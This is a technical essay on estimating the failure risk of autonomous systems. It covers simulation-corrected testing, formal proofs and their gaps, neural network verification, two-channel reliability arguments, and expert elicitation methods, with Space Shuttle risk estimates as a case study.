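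Even when the distance D is small, the failure probability averaged over the suite can differ from the one in actual use by as much as D. With a distance of 0.0045, the suite average could therefore understate the failure rate by about one in 220 demands, if the system always fails in the conditions that are under-represented in the suite. If the suite has too many hard cases, an assessor can correct for this by weighting each category by θₖ/πₖ, as in importance sampling, but weighting cannot help with a category that has no scenarios.

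### Pairing real and simulated trials

To find out whether the simulator behaves like the real world, testers have to run the same cases in both. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, which uses such pairs to correct the results of a large number of simulations. The paper tests the method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box.

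The method starts with a random sample of cases from the range the robot should handle, for example different objects in different starting positions. The testers build a simulated copy of each case and record a simulated score f, from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. They then choose n of the cases at random and run those on the real robot as well, which gives real scores Y. With N cases left that are only simulated, the estimate of the robot's real average score is

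(average of f over all n + N cases) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

The second term is the correction, which the paper calls the rectifier. If the simulated average is 0.70 and the real robot scores 0.06 less than its simulated copy on average, the estimate is 0.64. If the simulator always overstates the score by the same amount, the correction removes the error. The correction is less precise when the difference varies unpredictably from case to case.

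SureSim's last step is to compute a confidence interval. It uses an existing procedure for averages of bounded quantities, which remains valid for small samples and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. More simulations nearly eliminate the uncertainty in the first term but not in the correction, which comes from the n pairs, so the interval eventually stops narrowing. When Badithela and colleagues resampled their simulations up to 50,000 times, the more efficient versions of SureSim had stopped improving by about 5,000.

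In one experiment, researchers tested robot software that had learned to pick up a tomato on other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 further simulations, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval that narrow without simulation. In a second experiment, with a general-purpose robot model called π₀, it needed over 20% fewer.

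The method failed when the researchers dropped the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions. From the other three, the robot succeeded more often, and the simulator could no longer predict which trials would go badly. The differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, so adding simulations, however many, gave no better estimate than the real trials alone. This is discouraging for safety work, where the system has usually passed the easy tests and the remaining failures are subtle.

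SureSim's guarantee requires the extra simulated cases to come from the same distribution as the real ones. The experiments had only about 120 real objects, so the researchers took the extra simulated objects from online libraries and filtered out those unlike anything in the real set. The correction measures the simulator's error on the real objects, so it doesn't show whether the library objects come from the same distribution.

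### Control variates for self-driving cars

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a similar correction, but scale the simulated results by a factor that depends on how well they track the real ones. This is the method of control variates. With n pairs, k further simulations and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the best choice of factor gives a variance of

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F),

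where F is the real measurement. As k grows, the variance approaches 1 − ρ² times what it would be without simulation. A correlation of 0.7 can therefore cut it by about half at most, and a correlation of 0.1 by only 1%.

The correlation largely explains why the results of the two methods vary so much:

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues, tomato-trained robot | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
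| Badithela and colleagues, π₀ from four positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues, π₀ from three positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Luo and colleagues, car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Luo and colleagues, walking robot | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

The intersection result is the most impressive, since 138 paired scenes and 781 further simulations gave the same precision as 807 real scenes. But the study measured the average closest distance to another vehicle, and the simulator had reconstructed the paired scenes from recordings of the same drives, so a high correlation is unsurprising and doesn't show that the simulator would predict collisions. Luo and colleagues themselves say that the method covers average performance, not rare, severe outcomes. Badithela and colleagues also object that the method's intervals have no guarantee for small samples. When they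 used one simulator to stand in for reality, the intervals sometimes contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that doesn't need matched pairs. It trains a neural network on simulations, older software versions and data from other cities to predict real results, then corrects the predictions with real measurements. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. The measurements used for the correction still have to come from the current system under the conditions in which it will operate, so old data can make the estimate more precise but cannot replace new trials.

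### Betting on the next real trial

Another approach uses simulation only to decide how to analyse the real trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) introduced it for getting a single best estimate, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extended it to a confidence interval.

The interval comes from a series of imaginary bets. For every candidate value μ of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ before each real trial. If the trial's result is y and the stake is λ, the money is multiplied by

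1 + λ(y − μ).

If μ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of the gambler's money ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The analyst therefore rules out every value of μ for which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. This interval is valid after every trial, so testers can look at the results as they arrive and stop when they like. Doing so would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

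The method uses predictions from several simulators to set the size of its bets. Each simulator predicts an average and a spread, and those that have predicted the real results well so far get more weight. Better predictions lead to bets that rule out wrong values sooner, but the interval stays valid even when poor predictions leave it wide, because only real results settle the bets. Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data and on real robots, including a humanoid following movement commands and a four-legged robot recovering from a push. Their intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of the methods they compared it with, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. The comparison excludes SureSim, which they could apply to only one of their tasks.

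### The limit for rare failures

All of these experiments estimate averages such as a success rate or a typical distance. Claims about residual risk concern failures that may never occur in the real trials, and here simulation gives much less help. A real failure is either one that the simulator reproduces or one that it misses, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real system fails and simulated system passes).

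Running more simulations can make the estimate of the first term on the right as precise as needed, but only pairs provide evidence about the second. Suppose testers run 3,000 pairs and never see the real system fail where the simulated one passes. By the formula for failure-free tests, such cases may still occur up to once in 1,000 demands, at 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 pairs, however many simulations are run. Without a simulator, it would take the same number of real trials to show that the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands.

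Betting has the same limit, even if the simulators are perfect. When every real trial passes, the largest stake the rules allow multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − μ) with each trial, where μ is now a candidate failure probability. The gambler therefore needs about 3/μ trials to reach 20 units, the same number as in a failure-free test.

Pairing real trials with simulated ones is more useful when the real system sometimes fails and the simulator reproduces the failures. If 6 of 3,000 real trials fail, those trials alone put the failure probability below about four in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the simulated system failed in the same six cases and in no others, and many further simulations confirm its failure rate of two in 1,000, the limit drops modestly, to three in 1,000.

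Testers can also concentrate the pairs on dangerous encounters. If run-outs make up one demand in 100, then 3,000 staged run-outs without a missed failure limit missed failures from run-outs to one in 100,000 demands. The other 99% of demands then have no pairs, so to claim a low failure probability there, an assessor needs some other reason to trust the simulator, such as well-tested physics or a long road record in those conditions.

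An assessment of a simulator's credibility has to specify which quantities testers compared with real-world measurements, and under which conditions. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* notes that some studies report failure rates without any evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. Good agreement on one quantity is not enough, because a simulator can reproduce the distances between cars almost perfectly and still render glare on a wet road that is much easier for the detector to handle than real glare.

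## Formal proofs and the doubt they leave

A formal proof covers more cases than any number of tests or simulations, but it covers them in a mathematical model, not on the street. The model of the shuttle's safety monitor contains the measured speed v, the measured distance d to the nearest object, the delay τ before the brakes act, and the deceleration a that they achieve. The shuttle then needs a distance of

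vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. The proof shows that the monitor commands braking whenever d falls to this distance. To conclude that the shuttle stops in time, engineers must also assume that the sensor never overstates the distance, that the brakes achieve a, and that nobody steps out at closer range.

At 5 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the shuttle's stopping distance is 7.5 metres. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the shuttle needs 12.5 metres to stop, and it hits a stationary object 7.5 metres away at about 3.5 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but it applies only when the shuttle can decelerate at 2.5 m/s².

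The same limit applies when software does the proving. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. A model checker examines every sequence of states the model allows, but a real radiation sensor may still read too low. The paper also uses a model checker that calculates probabilities. Its results are exact for the model, but they are only as good as the engineers' estimates of how likely each step is.

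### Three sources of doubt

A system with a proof can still fail because the engineers proved the wrong property. For the shuttle, they might have proved something about objects straight ahead when the danger on a bend is to one side. The system can also fail because an assumption doesn't hold in use, such as when the brakes slip, or because the proof or the tool that produced it is faulty. A faulty tool might accept a proof with a missing case.

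American Airlines Flight 903 shows the harm that a wrong property can do. In 1997 a monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had asked of it, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, so a proof of its code would not have helped.

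A wrong property or a faulty proof is there from the start and stays until somebody finds it, so the assessor's doubt about it is epistemic. A failed assumption comes and goes with the weather and the traffic, so it has a frequency. The chance of failure on a demand is then at most

w·f + z·g + h,

where w is the probability that the property is wrong, and f is the chance that such an error causes a failure on a given demand. The probability that the proof or tool is faulty is z, with g as the matching chance of failure, and h is the chance that an assumption fails on a given demand. The sum remains a valid upper limit even if several of these things happen together.

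Suppose that w is 1%, z is 0.1%, f and g are both 1%, and an assumption fails on one demand in 2,000. The limit is then about one failure in 1,600 demands, mostly because an assumption may fail. If the assessor cannot justify a value below 1 for either f or g, the limit rises to about one in 87, and most of it comes from doubt about the property.

Of these quantities, h is the easiest to measure, because operators can log how often the brakes underperform or the range sensor misreads a known distance. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose software that monitors the assumptions during operation and reopens the relevant claim in the assurance case when an assumption fails. Estimates of w depend mostly on judgement, while estimates of z can use the record of earlier proofs and tools.

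### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers reviewed the code, fed the systems duplicated network packets and failed disk writes, and found 16 bugs:

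| Source of doubt | Where the bugs lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed assumption | Layer connecting verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Wrong property | Specifications | 2 | A check tested the wrong variable, so it always passed |
| Faulty proof or tool | Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, a build tool reported even false programs as verified |

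Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. One crash happened inside code generated from the verified program, which ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not consider. The other specification bug is disputable. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of one system to let it carry out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant their specification to rule this out. A user who assumed that the specification did rule it out would still have been relying on a proof of the wrong property.

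The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to agree on their data. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but the result suggests that the proofs removed the errors they covered.

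These counts do not give a failure rate, because they don't show how often each bug would cause trouble in use. They are more informative about whether a verified system is free of faults. All three systems had at least one, so near-certainty is hard to justify for software of this size, between 20,000 and 54,000 lines. A monitor with a few hundred lines should do better. The system with the fewest unverified parts had no bugs in its connecting layer, which also favours simplicity. But the shuttle's monitor still needs a connecting layer to read the sensor and pass the command to the brakes.

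Bugs have also been found in other verified software. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested 11 compilers, programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof. Sometimes the proof covers only a design. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* warns that production code based on a proven design is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. Testing can address much of this doubt. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test the assumptions, specifications and verifiers, and the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their own study.

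### What can be proved about a neural network

Because there is no definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, researchers usually prove a narrower property of image networks, called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in x by more than a small number ε.

To prove this, a program called a verifier replaces each pixel with a range of values and calculates the range that each layer of the network can produce. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the property holds. Otherwise the ranges may be too wide, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

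Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for networks trained to be robust. One network classifies 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier can also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, 57.2% are classified correctly and 35.5% can also be proven robust. Across six such networks, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit per image on 5% of 60,000 images.

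Each proof covers only the immediate surroundings of one image, and the next pedestrian will produce an image that none of the proofs cover, so these percentages are not failure rates for a detector in use. A network can also give the same wrong answer throughout the region a proof covers. If the test images were a random sample of actual use, 66% would estimate how often the network is both correct and provably stable, but that estimate would depend on the sampling and have all the limits of statistical testing.

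The regions are also physically tiny. One benchmark in the competition covers an indoor robot's camera that turns slightly or shifts by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Engine vibration moves a shuttle's camera further than that. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, conclude that robustness around individual points is not evidence that a whole system is robust. They suspect that some vision networks cannot be verified at all against the properties that matter for safety, but see better prospects for networks that plan a vehicle's movements.

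Proofs are more useful when a network has a few inputs with a clear physical meaning. The competition includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs describing the aircraft's state. Engineers can specify what the advice should be over a range of these states. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, proving the specified property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. These results don't show how often an aircraft would encounter a counterexample. A proof about a control loop with a learned detector also needs assumptions about the detector's errors.

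### When verifiers are wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers recorded at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools. One unfinished tool had 955 incorrect results, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. Two established tools, NeuralSAT and nnenum, had 94 and 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones.

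The winner's error rate of about one in 3,000 is an unreliable estimate of z, the probability of a faulty proof, because the organisers' count includes missing counterexamples, which are not false proofs, and can leave out false proofs that nobody noticed. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the counterexample, they count a false proof as correct. Two of the benchmarks are designed to expose such errors. One consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, and the other hides counterexamples that standard searches have trouble finding. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers to judge the tools.

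Some results reported as "verified" are not proofs. One entrant, SobolBox, searches sampled inputs for violations and, if it finds none, can report that the property holds. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on a chip that rounds every result. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, so two chips that add in different orders can give slightly different scores, which can change an answer close to the decision boundary. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) to find images that a network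 misclassified even though a verifier had declared the region around the original image safe.

The competition's rules used to make this worse by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to obey the limits exactly and ran the network in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output met the conditions only to within 0.0001 still earned its tool points but could not be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that some borderline cases still depend on how the computer carries out the calculation. A proof produced on a laboratory machine may therefore not hold on the shuttle's chip unless the verifier allows for that chip's rounding.

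One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, so that assessors need to trust only the checker. This matters more as AI writes more of the verification tools. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. They hope eventually to require checkable proofs from every entrant.

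### The probability of perfection

A proof can support the claim that a component has no dangerous faults, though it cannot by itself give a failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. A component can meet its specification and still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. The assessor gives a probability q that the component is imperfect. One way to interpret q is as the share of programs with a fault among all those the same team might have written for the same task.

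This is useful for a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Suppose the complex channel fails on a demand with probability p, and the simple one is imperfect with probability q. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Therefore

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p·q.

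If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000.

Multiplying is valid because the simple channel's imperfection is a fixed property that does not vary from one demand to the next. For an assessor who already knows p, learning that the simple channel has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that the complex one fails on the next demand. Two ordinary failure probabilities cannot generally be multiplied, because the same conditions can make both channels fail. Suppose that low sun affects 1% of demands, and that two detectors each miss a pedestrian on a tenth of these and on no others. Each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently whenever the sun is low, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate failure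 probabilities.

In practice, the assessor knows neither p nor q, and beliefs about them can be linked. Suppose the developers were either careful, with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.001, or careless, with p = 0.0019 and q = 0.019. If both are equally likely, the averages are 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of p·q is 1.8 in 100,000, almost twice the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels and assuming that any such fault makes the system fail every time. With p and q now standing for the average estimates in the absence of common faults, the limit becomes

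C + (1 − C)·p·q.

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors apply to common-cause faults. If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000. Reducing both p and q to one in 10,000 would lower their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

Separate protections do sometimes fail because of a common fault. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although there was fuel elsewhere on board. The computer in charge of moving the fuel could not send its commands, but it still counted as healthy because the aircraft's criterion for a healthy computer was flawed. As a result, the fuel was not transferred and the aircraft disregarded a separate low-fuel warning.

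Another way to deal with linked beliefs is to state a confidence for each claim. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that q is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. Adding the 5% and 10% doubts gives this bound without assuming that the beliefs are independent, but a 15% doubt is large for a safety claim.

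Littlewood and Rushby consider a q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a simple, extensively verified channel, although they admit that nobody has much experience of assessing such probabilities. If the channel fails even once in testing, q becomes 1 and the developers have to replace the channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement from perfection to "quasi-perfection", which allows a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

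### Testing the premise on the shuttle

In the shuttle, the learned detector is the complex channel and the proven monitor is the simple one. This structure seems well suited to the argument, but the proof covers only the monitor's logic, and a perfect channel has to work on every demand, from its sensor onwards. If the range sensor is known to miss thin poles, the monitoring channel is certainly imperfect, so q equals 1 and the limit is no better than the detector's own failure probability.

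The assessor can still apply the argument to the logic alone and count the rest separately:

P(shuttle fails) ≤ p·q + P(detector fails and range sensor misleads) + P(brakes fail to stop it).

Littlewood and Rushby similarly add a separate term for parts that a system and its monitor share. They also treat the match between what a monitor measures and the real danger as a matter of reliability, not perfection, because it varies from one demand to the next.

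Suppose that the detector fails on one demand in 1,000, the logic has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the range sensor gives a misleading reading on one demand in 1,000, and the brakes fall short on one in 100,000. If the detector and the range sensor failed independently, the limit would be about one in 48,000. But fog can affect both a camera and a laser sensor. If the detector fails on a tenth of the demands on which the range sensor is misleading, the limit becomes about one in 8,000. Certainty that the logic is perfect would improve this only to about one in 9,000, so further work on the proof would achieve much less than road tests of the two sensors in fog.

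The monitor can also brake when it should not, and a working detector does not prevent this. Littlewood and Rushby argue that if a false alarm is dangerous, the chance that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may need to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise false alarms. The shuttle's operator could reduce the danger from unnecessary braking more easily by requiring passengers to sit.

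## Expert judgement as a source of probabilities

An assessor has to draw on experience, rather than a test, for figures like the 1% chance that the shuttle monitor's logic is imperfect. Bishop and colleagues expect judgement to remain important in claims about software because so much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

Estimates that look purely statistical also depend on judgement, through the choice of a prior, the decision to count miles driven by older software, and trust in a simulator. Judgement can also affect a failure count, because analysts decide which interventions were necessary. Salako and Muhammad give an illustrative log of 50,000 monitor decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the analysts had accepted two other needless interventions as justified, the true count would be six failures, 50% more than the four in the log.

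### Delphi and the Sheffield framework

Elicitation is a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts. The established precedent is NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accident risks at five American nuclear plants. Where data and models were insufficient, for example on how a containment building would fail, the study used panels of specialists. The specialists received training in expressing uncertainty as probabilities, studied and discussed the question, and then gave their own probability distributions in separate interviews. The analysts averaged these distributions with equal weights and used the results in their plant models, so the final risk figures included the experts' uncertainty.

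In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and usually anonymously. A coordinator summarises their answers and reasons, the experts revise, and the rounds continue until the answers settle or the coordinator stops the process. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But answers can also converge because experts move their estimates towards the middle of the group, which adds no knowledge.

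The Sheffield framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, brings the experts together with a facilitator. Suppose they must judge how often fog causes a false reading from the shuttle's range sensor. They all read the same dossier of evidence, then each privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and displays the curves, and the experts discuss why they differ. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The facilitator states what this distribution implies, such as a 5% chance that fog causes a false reading on more than one demand in 200, and the group adjusts the distribution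 if that seems wrong.

The wording of the questions affects the answers in any of these methods. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) reports that people give narrower distributions when asked for percentiles of a quantity than when asked how likely it is to exceed given values, although the two questions are equivalent in theory.

### Cooke's classical model

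Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, scores the experts, which Delphi and SHELF do not. It uses seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. A seed question for the shuttle might be how many times a similar vehicle braked hard last March. The expert gives a median, a low value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the scale into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

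Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. With N seed questions, let sₖ be the share of true answers that fall in bin k and pₖ the bin's stated probability. The mismatch is

T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

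The information score I rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a scale that covers the true answer and every expert's values, with 10% to spare at each end. If bin k takes up a fraction rₖ of the scale, the score is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

averaged over the seed questions. Each expert's weight is proportional to C × I, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions.

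Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. On every question, A's 90% range covers the middle 60% of the scale and B's covers the middle 20%, with the median at the centre. Without a cut-off, the scores are:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 99% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 1% |

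B is five times as informative, but six of the ten true answers fall outside B's ranges, which should contain about nine of them. If A puts the average failure probability of a component at one in 1,000 and B puts it at one in 100,000, the weighted average is about one in 1,000. Equal weights would give a similar figure, one in 2,000, because the higher estimate dominates the average. The weights matter more when the better expert gives the lower estimate. If the two weights were swapped, the average would be about one in 43,000.

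The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. If all ten concern the same unusually wet month, one surprise can make many answers wrong. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the ten questions in the example carried only as much information as five independent ones, T would halve, B's calibration score would rise to 0.057, and B's weight would rise from 1% to 25%.

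### Tests of weighted panels

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions, and about three quarters of the experts failed a test of calibration at the 5% level. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, the results suggested that about four fifths of the panels had real differences in skill that luck would not explain.

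To test whether weighting helps, they calculated the weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Panels weighted this way beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, while the average calibration score fell from 0.54 to 0.43. A safety assessor may not want narrower distributions at the expense of calibration, since a range that is too narrow can leave out a dangerous value.

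*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier comparison judged the panels by the same formula that sets the weights, calibration multiplied by information. The objection also applies to the 42 wins. A fairer measure is how close the panel's median comes to the truth, which neither the calibration score nor the information score rewards. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cites an analysis of older studies in which the weighted panel's median was closer in 74% of predictions on questions not used to set the weights.

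Other tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that weighting beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that both analyses were biased against weighted panels because they left out one question at a time. Weighting probably helps when one expert is clearly better than the others and good seed questions exist. Otherwise equal weights are a reasonable default, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which they did about as well.

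However the experts are weighted, the analyst should average their probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that a value is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it is between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging best guesses can also mislead. In one study that Cooke and colleagues describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

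### Experts on failure probabilities

Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts familiar with safety systems to estimate how likely a safety function was to fail per demand. The experts gave estimates after a 20-minute presentation, again after individually asking for more information, again after seeing the information the others had received, and finally after a Delphi discussion. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure probability. The others were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than one demand in 100, but the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was about one in 100, because of the 10% chance they gave to higher values.

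The experiment shows how far specialists can disagree about the same documents, but not who was right, because the true failure probability was not known. Leaving out the three doubters would also be a judgement. If all the experts are weighted equally, these three carry a quarter of the weight and would raise the panel's average well above one in 100.

Strigini describes an experiment in which engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before it collapsed. Their predictions formed two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95% limits of both groups.

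### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew for long enough that its engineers' and managers' risk estimates can be checked against its record. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written after the loss of Challenger in 1986, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have expected to lose one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

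Estimates of the probability of main engine failure also differed. The manufacturer's engineers estimated it at one in 10,000, NASA's engineers at one in 300, and NASA's managers at one in 100,000. Earlier rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was reasonable for mature solid-fuel rockets, and that special care might bring it below one in 100. NASA officials disregarded the earlier flights because those rockets carried no crew, and argued that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

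According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the National Research Council later found that NASA relied too much on qualitative risk assessment and recommended more quantitative methods. NASA later built a full risk model with contributions from almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues report a risk of one in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from one in 123 to one in 59. By then NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 missions. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million.

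The engineers were much closer, but probably too optimistic as well. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, calculated that the risk fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme but barely fell during the first 25 flights. That would put the risk at the time of Challenger nearer one in ten. This estimate was made in hindsight using a model that draws on Shuttle failure data, so it is not a fully independent check. The flight record alone is compatible with an average risk from about one in 500 to one in 18, a range that includes the engineers' figure but is far from the managers' figure.

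### Why good calibration may not extend to rare events

An expert who does well on seed questions may still misjudge the probability of a failure that happens once in a million demands. Seed questions usually test whether an expert's 90% ranges are right, which reveals little about the extreme tail. To check limits that the true value should exceed only once in 1,000 times, an analyst would need about 3,000 independent seed questions with no misses, by the same formula as for failure-free tests. The studies that Colson and Cooke examined had between 7 and 17 seed questions.

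Experts also get little practice with such events. Strigini argues that intuitive expertise requires seeing many similar problems and finding out which answers were correct. To judge that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, an expert would need to have seen several similar programs achieve this, and nobody can observe them for long enough. A prediction that a system will miss a very demanding target is easier to trust, because the expert may well have seen such projects fail.

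One remedy is to ask experts about frequencies they have experienced. Strigini cites evidence that people reason better about numbers of events than about the probability of a single event. For the shuttle, experts could estimate how often fog occurs, how often the range sensor misreads in fog, and how often the camera misses a pedestrian when the sensor misreads in fog. The analyst then multiplies the three estimates. This also multiplies their errors, so if each estimate is three times too low, the product is 27 times too low.

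Assessors can also ask an expert for a single statement instead of a full probability distribution, such as "I am 90% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000." The expert may be able to defend that statement without having a view on the rest of the distribution, and conservative Bayesian inference can use it to limit the choice of prior.

### Language models in place of the panel

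Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced a Delphi panel with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They needed probabilities for the individual claims and doubts in a safety case to calculate confidence in the whole case. They gave the instances 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and used a setting that makes answers more varied. After each round, every instance received a summary of the previous answers. The process ended when the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final probability was a weighted average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had varied less between rounds.

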